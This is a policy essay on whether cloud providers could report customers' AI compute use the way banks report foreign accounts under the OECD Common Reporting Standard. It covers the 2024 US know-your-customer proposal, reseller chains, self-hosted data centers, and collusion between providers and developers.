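# Where the comparison between banks and cloud providers fails in reporting compute use

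## What banks report, and the proposal that cloud providers do the same

Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks and other financial institutions tell tax authorities about the accounts of foreign residents, and the tax authorities exchange those reports every year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes many of the world's tax rules, adopted the standard in 2014 at the G20's request. By late 2025, 116 jurisdictions had begun to exchange reports, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). The reports they exchanged in 2024 covered 171 million accounts and almost €13 trillion.

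Since 2023 some researchers have argued that cloud providers should do something similar for the computing power they rent to AI developers, by identifying their customers, recording how much they use, and reporting the largest users to a government. The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule along these lines for foreign customers in January 2024. Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and developers rent much of it, so cloud providers see activity that governments do not. If states ever agree to limit or supervise such training, each will want to know what is happening in the others' territory. States already get this kind of information from private firms' records through bank reporting, but data centers may lack some of the features of banking that make this possible.

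### One account, from opening to exchange

Suppose a woman who lives in France opens a savings account in Mauritius. The OECD's *Consolidated Text of the Common Reporting Standard 2025* (2025) contains the rules that apply to her, merging the original standard with amendments that followed its first full review. Mauritius put the amended rules into law for 2026 through the *Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (Government Gazette of Mauritius, 2026).

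When she opens the account, the bank must obtain a self-certification, in which she states where she is resident for tax purposes. If she names a state with which Mauritius has agreed to share information, she must also give her date of birth and her taxpayer number there. The bank must confirm that the self-certification is reasonable given everything else it collected at opening, including the identity documents that money-laundering rules already require it to hold, but it does not investigate her tax affairs. It may not rely on a self-certification that it knows, or has reason to know, is wrong. It would have reason to know this if, for example, she claimed to live in Mauritius but supplied only a French address.

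Under the older guidance, an account holder resident in two states at once could apply the tie-breaker rules in tax treaties and certify only one residence, so the other state might receive nothing. The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2023) explains that, under the amendments, the holder certifies every residence and each partner state among them gets a report.

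When a company holds the account, the bank first determines where the company itself is resident. It then checks whether the company is "passive", which broadly means that at least half its income, or at least half its assets, relates to investments rather than an active business. If so, the bank identifies the people who control the company and reports those who live in partner states. To identify them, it may rely on its money-laundering checks, provided these meet the 2012 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The standard exempts some account holders altogether, including government bodies and companies with publicly traded shares.

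After the year ends, the bank fills in a fixed set of fields.

| Subject | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| Holder | Name, address, state or states of tax residence, taxpayer number, date of birth, in some cases place of birth, and whether a valid self-certification exists |
| People who control a company | The same particulars for each reportable person, with the role that gives that person control |
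| Account | Number, type, whether it is new or predates the rules, and whether it is joint, with the number of holders |
| Bank | Name and identifying number |
| Amount held | Balance or value at the end of the year, or the fact that the account closed |
| Amounts paid during the year | Interest on a deposit account; on a custodial account, interest, dividends, other income and gross proceeds from sales |
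| Unit | The currency of each amount |

The list is short, given that the reports cover trillions of euros. It leaves out individual transactions, counterparties and the purpose of the money. It does include both a stock (the balance) and a flow (the interest), which helps expose evasion. A holder who empties a savings account on December 30 and refills it in January reports a balance near zero, but the year's interest still shows. Several of the fields are new, including the one on self-certification, which the OECD added so that the receiving authority could judge how reliable the rest of the report is. A report on computing power could easily include a similar field.

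The following year, the bank sends the report to the tax authority of Mauritius, which forwards it to France. The legal basis is a multilateral agreement between tax authorities that Mauritius signed in October 2014, with an addendum of December 2025 for the wider set of fields. French officials can then compare the report with what the woman declared. The bank never deals with France, and France receives the report whether or not it suspects her of anything. The bank reports every ordinary new account whose holder lives in a partner state, whatever the balance.

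### Why this works for banks

Bank reporting depends on four conditions. The bank's ledger creates the customer's claim, the unit reported is money, few people can hold large financial wealth without an intermediary, and the bank answers to an authority where it is resident.

The ledger matters most, and people outside finance tend to misjudge it. A deposit is not a pile of notes that the bank counts. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money in the modern economy*, describe it as an IOU from the bank to its customer, and they put 97% of the money held by the British public in that form at the end of 2013. When a bank lends someone £100 and credits the account, the money did not exist until the credit, as the Bank of England's *How is money created?* puts it. The balance that reaches the tax authority is therefore the debt itself, and no measurement stands between the two. An entry that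 is too low costs the customer money and one that is too high costs the bank, so both have reasons to keep the number right before any official reads it. (Shares in a custodial account fit less neatly, because the underlying claim is on the company that issued them.)

A depositor has an incentive to check that her balance is correct, but not that her identity details are, and she may be happy for her residence to be wrong. That is probably why the standard has a few lines on the balance and dozens of pages on establishing who the holder is. A cloud provider is in a weaker position on both the amount and the identity. Its chips do their work whether or not a log records it, so its usage data is more like a meter reading than a ledger. Billing gives the provider and the customer some reason to dispute errors, but only while they deal at arm's length.

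Bank reports are also easy to combine because they measure money. Each amount is reported with its currency, so an official in Paris can use exchange rates to add a balance in Mauritius to one in Singapore. There is no such market rate for converting hours on one kind of chip into hours on another.

The condition about intermediaries holds only for some wealth. The standard's definition of a financial asset excludes directly owned real property, and a gold bar in a private safe isn't held in an account. The standard covers wealth that consists of claims on somebody else, which was enough for most of its history. Then people began to hold crypto-assets in wallets unaffiliated with any service provider and transfer them across borders, and the OECD concluded that this put recent gains in tax transparency at risk. It responded with a second standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which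 requires exchanges and other service providers to report. By late 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to it, with the first exchanges of information due in 2027. The framework still depends on a firm to do the reporting, and someone who keeps crypto-assets in her own wallet has no provider that holds an account for her. An AI developer that owns its chips is in much the same position, because no cloud provider can report its use of them.

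Under the standard, where a bank must report depends on location. A bank resident in Mauritius reports there but leaves out its foreign branches, and the Mauritian branch of a foreign bank also reports in Mauritius. Each participating state must have rules to make its institutions comply and to stop them from arranging their business to avoid reporting. The system therefore depends on states joining and enforcing these rules. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council* rests on the expectation that every financial center will apply the single standard, so that none gains an advantage by staying out. Of 108 jurisdictions whose effectiveness the OECD's peer reviewers had assessed by late 2025, 68 were on track, 19 were partially compliant and 21 were non-compliant. So even for banks, which have a decade of practice and a mature licensing system, the condition that states join and enforce the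 rules is only partly met.

### What a cloud provider rents out

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes from AI chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, which carry out vast numbers of simple arithmetic steps in parallel. Each step, usually a multiplication or an addition, is called an operation. Engineers measure the amount of work done in FLOP (floating-point operations) and how fast a chip can work in FLOP per second, just as they would measure the distance a car has covered in kilometres and its top speed in kilometres per hour.

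A training run is the workload that produces a model from data. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. The work that goes into a training run follows from four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the workload achieves. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization, they perform roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill for the same run would show 21.6 million chip-hours. To convert chip-hours to operations, someone has to know the type of chip and supply a figure for utilization.

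A cloud provider owns or operates the data centers that house these chips, supplies the power, cooling and networking, and rents the machines out. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the customer decides what software to run. When a customer pays to use a ready-made model instead, the seller controls the model and the customer only sends it requests. A provider that rents out machines knows how many a customer has, how long the customer rents them and how much power they use. It is harder to say how much the provider can tell about the work the machines are doing. Some providers also sell confidential computing, which is hardware protection that hides the customer's code and data from the provider.

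### How the comparison entered AI policy

Microsoft had already called for customer checks modeled on banking, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the first detailed treatment of the idea. It began with a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet a Chinese company could rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim argued against banning such rentals because they thought American firms would lose market share and Chinese customers would turn to other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting, since a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while a chip can't be recalled after export.

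The proposed scheme would apply above a threshold measured in total operations, set at first around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. In 2023, only a handful of projects would have exceeded it. Above the threshold, a provider would collect much of what a bank collects about a corporate client: proof of incorporation, directors, and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company). It would ask in general terms what the compute was for, look into any firm the customer sublet it to, and watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose. If a customer matched a "high-risk" profile, the provider would report it to the government. Possible warning signs include a place on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than the leading models at the time had needed.

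Egan and Heim described problems with the banking precedent. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. People also learned to split cash into sums below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try splitting large projects in the same way.

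Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, turned the scheme into a general account of what providers could do for AI regulation, and gave them four roles:

- Securing: protecting models, data and infrastructure against theft and attack.
- Record keeping: retaining high-level information on customers and their usage, so that investigators can later trace an incident to a real company.
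- Verifying: checking who the customer is, what broad type of workload it runs and how much compute the workload consumes.
- Enforcing: limiting or refusing compute to customers who break the rules.

Providers already do much of the security and record keeping, because customers demand security and billing requires records. Verifying goes beyond current practice, and enforcing makes a supplier something like a gatekeeper. Heim and colleagues compare these roles to those of financial institutions, which keep records, verify identities and block illicit flows of money. They add that far fewer providers can host frontier AI work than there are banks in the world, so a supervisor would have fewer firms to watch. However, their definition of a compute provider is broader than the usual meaning of cloud provider. It includes companies that run large data centers purely for their own use, which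 have no outside customers to identify.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a duty separate from the four roles, and they would apply it sparingly. In many cases, the provider would keep its records to itself until an authority with legal power asked for them, though a large training run might justify a report without any request. They also leave most international questions open, especially the legal ones.

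### Two financial models that people run together

Reporting rules for cloud providers could follow either of two sets of banking rules. Egan and Heim borrowed from the rules against money laundering. An agreement under which states routinely share information about compute would look much more like the Common Reporting Standard.

| | Checks against money laundering | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
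| What triggers a report | Suspicious activity or, in the United States, transactions above $10,000 in a day | An account whose holder lives in a partner state |
| Role of the bank's judgment | Large: the bank rates risks and decides what looks suspicious | Small: the same fields apply to every reportable account |
| First recipient | A financial intelligence unit, such as FinCEN in the US Treasury | The tax authority |
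| Passage to other states | Cooperation among 166 intelligence units in the Egmont Group | Automatic, every year |
| Source of the international rules | Financial Action Task Force | OECD |

Suspicion-based reporting suits a government that wants early warning about particular actors, but it is less suited to a treaty. A treaty partner can ask whether a country has passed on a report for every training run above an agreed size and get a yes-or-no answer, but no outsider could determine whether that country's cloud providers are suspicious enough of their customers. Reports with fixed fields also leave a provider less room to do a valued client a favor.

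Reports under the tax model, however, are only as reliable as the identity checks behind them. Banks had a duty to make these checks, with its own supervisors and penalties, long before 2014. Egan and Heim found no equivalent duty on American cloud providers in 2023. A reporting scheme for compute would have to introduce identity checks at the same time, or wait until they were in place.

Whichever model a drafter prefers, the path of the French depositor's report gives the order of the decisions:

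1. Who reports? In banking, the institution that maintains the account. Cloud capacity may pass through several firms before it reaches its user, and some users own their data centers.
2. On whom? The person behind the account, even when a company stands in front. For compute, that could be the customer who signs the contract, its owners, or whoever ends up running the workload.
3. How much? A balance in a currency. Compute has several candidate units, and each catches different customers.
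4. For what use? The tax report has no such field, since a euro of interest is income whatever the saver intends. For AI rules, the difference between training and inference may decide whether anything is reportable at all.
5. To which authority? The one where the bank or its branch is located. A data center, its operator and its customer can sit in three different states, and one of the three may have refused to take part.
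6. Checked against what? France has the depositor's tax return. A report on compute also needs a second record to set beside it.

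## Choosing the firm that reports and identifying its customer

A bank knows who its depositors are, records their transactions and can freeze their accounts. When a customer rents an AI chip, several firms may divide those functions among themselves.

### The chain behind one rented chip

Suppose a biotech start-up in Lisbon rents 500 chips for a month. It signs a contract with a reseller in Dublin, which buys capacity in bulk from a cloud provider. The provider runs the machines in a building that a property company owns. The chips may belong to another firm, such as a leasing company that financed them.

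| Party | Does it know the start-up's name? | Does it control the hardware? | What does it meter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | No, only the provider's | Only through its lease, for example by repossessing the chips | Usually nothing; it collects rent |
| Building landlord | No, only the provider's | It controls the doors and the power supply | Electricity for the provider's whole space |
| Cloud provider | Only if the start-up buys directly | Yes, it can cut off any machine | Machines and hours for each account |
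| Reseller | Yes, it signed the contract | Only as far as its own account allows | Each customer's share, for billing |
| Customer | Yes, and also anyone it is secretly working for | Only the software | Its own jobs |

The chain is often shorter, because the largest cloud providers own many of their chips and buildings and sell directly to big customers. In those cases, the provider is in much the same position as a bank. But if a reseller serves forty customers from one account, the provider may see only their combined use under the reseller's name.

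The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting companies, data centers and cloud providers, pointed out that when a reseller bills the customer, the infrastructure's owner may have no reason to collect the customer's contact and payment details. Resellers also guard their customer lists because a supplier with the list could approach the customers itself. BSA (2024), a software lobby whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, added that providers cannot see into a reseller's environment.

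### The US proposal of January 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) tried to write rules for this chain under two presidential orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 required the Department to make providers verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, of October 2023, added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

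The duties would have applied to every "US person" that offered infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. The Department left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. It also gave an example in which one company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in another company's building. The company doing the training has to report, not the building's owner.

Each provider would have had to run a written customer identification program. It would begin by establishing whether a prospective customer, or any of the customer's beneficial owners, was foreign. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. From foreign customers and owners, the provider would then collect:

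- name and address, and for a company the jurisdiction where it was organized
- the location from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account

The provider had to verify these identities before opening the account, using documents or other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could design its own procedures in proportion to risk. The program also had to cover what to do when a check failed, including when to refuse or close an account. Customers had to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner. The provider had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

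The U.S. Department of Commerce had no direct authority over a reseller in, say, Malaysia, so it directed its requirements at the American provider. The provider could sell to foreign resellers only if they ran an identification program of the same standard. It would have to hand over a reseller's written program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

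Most of the customer data would have stayed in the files of providers and resellers. Each year the Department would have received a certification with the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, the verification methods used, and details of accounts whose foreign holders remained unverified. It would not have received the names of ordinary customers who had passed the checks. In this respect the proposal was closer to anti-money-laundering rules than to the Common Reporting Standard.

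Large training runs were the exception. A provider would have had to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning that it had occurred. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would have included the customer's identity and ultimate beneficial owner, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the finished model against theft. The proposal set no threshold for a large model. The Department intended to publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed.

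This training report is the closest thing in the proposal to a bank's annual return, and a drafter could reuse much of it. However, the Department decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. That omission would cause problems in an international exchange. Tax authorities rely on taxpayer numbers to match a foreign report with a person they already know, and reports on compute would need something similar, perhaps a company registration number.

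The proposal never took effect. On January 20, 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2025), which was the stated legal basis for the training reports and for the separate duty to make foreign resellers check their customers. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, and a March 2026 notice still lists it among the measures under the national emergency on cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026). A rule on customer identification could therefore still go ahead. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce appears neither to have finalized nor to have formally withdrawn it since. In November 2026, Commerce turned to export licenses to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final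 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains.

### How many firms, and at what cost?

The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that its proposal would cover between 25 and 1,837 firms. It reached the low figure by counting a core group of American providers and assuming that no domestic resellers existed. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, although it expected that most did not resell cloud services.

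The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the Department had counted the wrong industry, because the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting fitted the proposal's definitions much better. That category contained over 17,000 entities. The definitions were broad, covering processing, storage and networks, including free trials, wherever customers could run software of their choice. The Department said it also meant to include services that speed up the delivery of web pages. The Coalition feared that somebody starting a blog might have to go through an identity check.

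The Coalition also disputed the Department's estimate that each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. It cited a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, in which a single know-your-customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

These figures probably describe different customers. At the Department's rate of $118 an hour, even $4,500 pays for only about 38 hours of work, so most of the 210 days must be waiting time. Twenty minutes may be enough to identify an individual who pays by credit card and sends a passport scan, but not a company owned through two trusts and a holding company. A foreign developer that wanted to hide a large training run would probably look more like the company, so the bank figures are the safer guide for the customers that matter most to an AI agreement.

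But the cost also matters least to these customers. With the chips and 40% utilization of the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost around $208 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. A $4,500 identity check would add about 0.002%.

The total cost depends far more on which customers have to be checked. The Department assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check. If 1,837 firms each made 1,000 checks at $4,500, they would spend over $8 billion a year, compared with the Department's upper estimate of $172 million for the whole proposal. Checking a hundred very large customers at the same price would cost $450,000. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for the few customers of this size. BSA similarly asked the Department to limit the training reports to foreign customers with access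 to a very large, defined amount of compute, and suggested 10^26 operations as the threshold.

Dropping all checks on smaller accounts would go too far, because developers could then easily do the splitting that Egan and Heim expected. A developer could put each part of its project in the name of a different subsidiary. To notice this, a provider has to know that the accounts have a common owner before any of them becomes large.

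A light check on mid-sized accounts and a full check on large ones would deal with most of this problem at a much lower cost than the 2024 proposal.

Both trade bodies complained that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everybody. That is true, but banks also ask every new account holder where they live, even though the great majority live in the bank's own country. Asking added little work for banks because they already had to identify everyone.

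The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also doubted that identity checks would work at all. It quoted a September 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that such checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. This is a serious objection to the 2021 order, because a hacker needs a cheap server for a few days and can use a stolen identity. The objection is much weaker against a scheme for large training runs, where the customer has to sign a contract worth millions and stay for months. BSA wanted the Department to separate the two orders largely for this reason, and accepted that know-your-customer rules could play an important role in AI policy if they targeted the most capable models.

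BSA proposed requiring customers to report their own training runs instead. It argued that providers often can't readily see what a customer is running, and that disclosing this information might violate the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. Customers do know more about their own projects, but a bank's report is useful to France because it comes from someone other than the taxpayer, and a scheme that relied only on customers' declarations would lose that benefit. It would be better to require reports from both, with a law that expressly permits providers to disclose the few fields in theirs.

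BSA also wanted providers to keep identity records for 90 days instead of two years. If authorities exchanged reports yearly, a foreign authority might then ask about a customer whose records the provider had already deleted.

### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

In August 2024, Reuters reported on public tender documents from Chinese institutions that had sought access to restricted American technology through the cloud. According to one document, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account to use Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which US export controls barred from sale to China. The university got access through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. This did not break the export rules of the time, which allowed cloud rental.

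If the 2024 proposal had been in force and Amazon's American company had supplied the account, Yunda would probably have counted as a foreign reseller. Amazon would have had to make sure that Yunda identified its customers, and Yunda could easily have identified a university that had put its name in a public tender. Yunda would have kept that name in its files, and Amazon would have listed Yunda, but not the university, in its annual certification to the Department.

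A training report would not have revealed the university either. Even at $3 per chip-hour, a low price for an H100 in 2024, the money would have bought about 9,300 hours, or roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is less than 1/7,000 of the threshold BSA suggested. An agreement on the largest training runs should not have to reveal a purchase this small, but a government that wants to keep certain chips out of Chinese hands altogether would need a much lower threshold or a list of customers that providers must refuse.

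Yunda could have weakened the checks further by opening the account as an ordinary customer and not mentioning that it meant to resell. Amazon would then have correctly verified Yunda's name, address and owners but learned nothing about the university. Even a declared reseller has a reason to be lenient, since it earns money from the customer it is supposed to check. American officials would also find it hard to inspect a reseller based in China.

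Banking has a partial remedy for customers who act on someone else's behalf. Under the Common Reporting Standard, when anyone other than a financial institution holds an account as an agent or nominee, the bank must treat the person they act for as the account holder. A cloud provider could likewise require each large customer to certify whether it is using the compute for itself and, if not, to name the user. If the customer lied, the authorities would at least have a clear offense to punish. The provider may also have grounds for suspicion, for example when a small trading company with no AI staff rents a thousand chips.

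### Who should report

The firm that has the contract with the user should report, provided an authority can hold it to account. Landlords and chip owners should not file customer reports, because they know only their own tenant or lessee. But they could help an authority find providers that have failed to register by naming the firm that operates the machines.

| Arrangement | Who identifies the user | Who reports |
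|---|---|---|
| A provider rents directly to the user, whoever owns the chips or the building | Provider | Provider |
| A reseller in a participating state stands between them | Reseller | Reseller for each large user; provider for the reseller's total |
| A reseller in a non-participating state stands between them | Reseller, which must give the names to the provider as a condition of supply | Provider |
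| A user leases a whole cluster and runs it alone | Provider | Provider, for the chips and dates; the user declares the work |
| One firm trains a model on behalf of another | The firm that does the training | That firm, naming its client; the provider reports the firm as its customer |
| A firm rents chips and sells access to a finished model | Provider identifies the firm | Provider, on the firm but not on the people who use its model |

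The different treatment of resellers follows banking practice. A bank does not report an account that belongs to another financial institution, because that institution has its own reporting duties. But for certain investment entities in states outside the system, the bank must identify the people who control the entity. For compute, the same approach would let a reseller in a participating state send its customer list directly to the authority without showing it to the cloud provider. The authority could also compare the reseller's reports with the provider's total.

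None of these arrangements covers a company that runs its own chips.

Customer identification carries over from banking better than any other part of the report because it has little to do with computing. Cloud customers, like bank customers, are people and companies, so providers can check the same passports and registration papers and apply the same tests of beneficial ownership. The 2024 proposal also borrowed a version of the "reason to know" standard, under which a provider that deliberately ignored signs of a large foreign training run would count as knowing about it. The weaknesses of the ownership tests carry over too. If five partners each own 20% of a company, they all fall below the ownership threshold, and the provider has no beneficial owner to name unless one of them exercises substantial control.

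## Companies and governments that run their own data centers

Reporting by cloud providers would miss self-hosting, where a developer runs its AI workloads in a data center it owns or controls. Bank reporting similarly misses wealth that people hold as gold or houses.

Tax authorities can tolerate the gap in banking because leaving the financial system is inconvenient. Gold pays no interest, a house takes months to sell, and suppliers accept neither as payment. Many wealthy people instead hold their accounts through a company, and banks still have to report those accounts. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, collected national totals from 16 countries. In the countries that broke them down by type of account holder, companies and other entities held on average 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the reported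 wealth.

AI developers have less reason to stay with a cloud provider than customers have to stay with a bank. A chip does the same work whoever owns it, and owning can be cheaper than renting. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, suggests in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that Google's compute costs less than half as much as renting Nvidia chips in the cloud.

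Capital is the main obstacle to building a data center, but some developers raise it quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips rented from Oracle. By September it was running 100,000 of its own chips at Colossus, a site near Memphis that received about $6 billion of investment that year. A reporting duty on cloud providers would have covered the Oracle cluster but not Colossus, which had five times as many chips.

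### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta run large cloud businesses, but ownership alone doesn't show whether a chip serves an outside customer or the owner's AI lab.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers used, wherever it came from. The estimates are given in H100-equivalents, which count each chip as a number of Nvidia H100s based on its peak speed.

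| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main suppliers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Rented, partly from a close partner |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Self-hosted by the parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google | Rented from close partners |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta; about 9% from cloud providers | Mostly self-hosted by the parent |
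| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX; about 10% from other sites and cloud providers | Mostly self-hosted by the parent |

OpenAI probably used the most compute of the five but owned almost none of it. The developers that did not rely on a cloud provider all belonged to companies that could pay for data centers with money from other businesses or investors. The wealth of a developer's parent company is therefore a better guide to whether the developer can self-host than the developer's size.

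AI developers that rent compute may not keep doing so. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than eight times what Colossus cost in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A reporting duty that applied only to rented compute would give them another reason to buy.

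The three developers with parent companies account for 52% of the total in the table, or about 50% without the small amounts that Meta and SpaceXAI rented. A rule requiring providers to report their outside customers would therefore have missed about half of the compute in the table. The estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips between AI labs and other work. If every error ran in the same direction, the three developers' share could be as low as 36% or as high as 70%.

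The gap could be wider for an international agreement, because the estimates leave out Chinese developers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all develop models and run large data centers.

Bank reporting has a large gap too. Boas and colleagues compared reports under the Common Reporting Standard with estimates of what households in five European countries held in offshore financial centers. On average, the reports covered between 54% and 70% of those holdings, depending on the correction for joint accounts that appear twice. But tax authorities don't know who owns the missing money, whereas the missing compute in Epoch AI's figures belongs to Google, Meta and SpaceX, and a government can require those companies to report directly.

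The duty to report should fall on whoever operates the data center, whether or not it has outside customers, because the same machines can switch between internal use and rental. SpaceX used Colossus for its own lab until May 2026, when it agreed to rent the entire original site and part of the second to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026. A law that covered only firms selling compute to others would not have applied to SpaceX until May.

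### When provider and developer share an interest

Heim and colleagues propose counting a provider's internal use of compute as customer use, so that a technology company can't avoid the rules by saying that it has no customer. This closes the legal gap, but the company still reports on itself, whereas a bank's report is valuable because the bank is independent of the customer. When Google assigns chips to DeepMind, both are part of the same company, so there is no invoice between two firms with opposing interests.

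Something similar happens in banking. Boas and colleagues cite research on "shell banks", which people may use to get around the standard because the account holder then does the reporting instead of a third party. The bank exists on paper and files what the law requires, but the account holder controls the figures.

Self-hosting companies also have many chips that they could quietly redirect to training. Meta had perhaps 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's best guess is that about half of them served its AI lab. Most of the rest ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that users see. If Meta moved a tenth of the chips outside its lab to training, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks at the speed and utilization of the earlier example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five developers'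 combined share at less than half of the world's AI compute, so a scheme that covered only known AI labs would miss most chips.

A company that runs its own data centers could report each site's total capacity and how much of it goes to its AI lab, other internal work and outside customers. This would make the lab's compute use harder to hide. Because the parts must add up to the total, the company could understate the lab's share only by overstating another, and an authority could compare the share rented to outside customers with what those customers declare.

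Close partners are a harder case because one firm bills the other, but both may gain from a false report. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon as examples, and also mentioned Anthropic's partnership with Google. By that classification, at most 31% of the compute in the table came from a provider without a close tie to the developer. The true figure is lower, because the 31% includes everything OpenAI rented from Microsoft.

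The ties take several forms, and a rule that looked only at shareholdings would overlook some of them:

- Revenue: Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales of its models through their platforms, about 8% of its revenue. Those partners earn more when Anthropic's models do well.
- Dedicated sites: Amazon built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic. With a second campus in Mississippi that probably serves the same customer, it may have supplied about half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025.
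- Dependence on one customer: a single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, brought in 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave would take a serious risk if it filed a report that this customer disliked.

These ties also change. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A drafter would do better to define close partners by tests than to list companies. An authority could apply the tests each year, using measures such as shares held, revenue shared and how much of the provider's sales come from the customer.

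Some providers compete with their customers. SpaceX and Google each have an AI lab and also rent compute to Anthropic. A rival has less to gain from hiding Anthropic's training runs, although SpaceX would risk $15 billion a year in rent by reporting them. Anthropic would not want a competitor to learn more about its work to complete a report. This is a good reason to limit the provider's report to facts it already has from billing and to get the rest from the developer.

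Heim and colleagues suggest several safeguards against collusion. Firms with ties to each other would face more outside scrutiny and reporting, and there would be a whistleblower program. In the longer term, providers would have to be sufficiently independent of their customers, possibly as a condition of an operating license or of access to advanced chips. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

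Full independence between provider and developer seems out of reach for the developers that matter most. Separating DeepMind from Google would be a drastic way to get an accurate report, and it would have to survive years of litigation. Outside auditors are more realistic. If the authority chose the auditors, rather than the company, they could compare the report with the provider's internal records of which team used which machines.

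Whistleblowers could help because a large training run involves many people, and some of them would notice if the company reported far less compute than it used. But an engineer who knows the size of a run may never see what the company told the government. The law could require companies to show the filed figures to the staff who run the clusters. Even then, many employees at AI companies own shares and could lose money if the authorities stop a run, so they may need a reward as well as protection from dismissal. I'd treat whistleblowing as a supplement to audits.

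### Governments as owners

The Common Reporting Standard largely exempts governments. In the version in the Mauritius Revenue Authority's *The Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amd) Reg 2026* (2026), government bodies, international organizations and central banks don't have to report as financial institutions. The exemption doesn't apply where these bodies carry on the kind of commercial business that banks, custodians and insurers do, or where a central bank keeps digital-currency accounts for the public.

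The definition of a government body includes ministries, provinces and cities, as well as separate companies that governments wholly own and control, provided that none of the income benefits a private person. It excludes rulers and officials acting in a private capacity.

This makes sense for a tax regime because a state doesn't evade its own income tax by keeping money in its treasury. The conditions remove the exemption when a private person could use a government body as cover.

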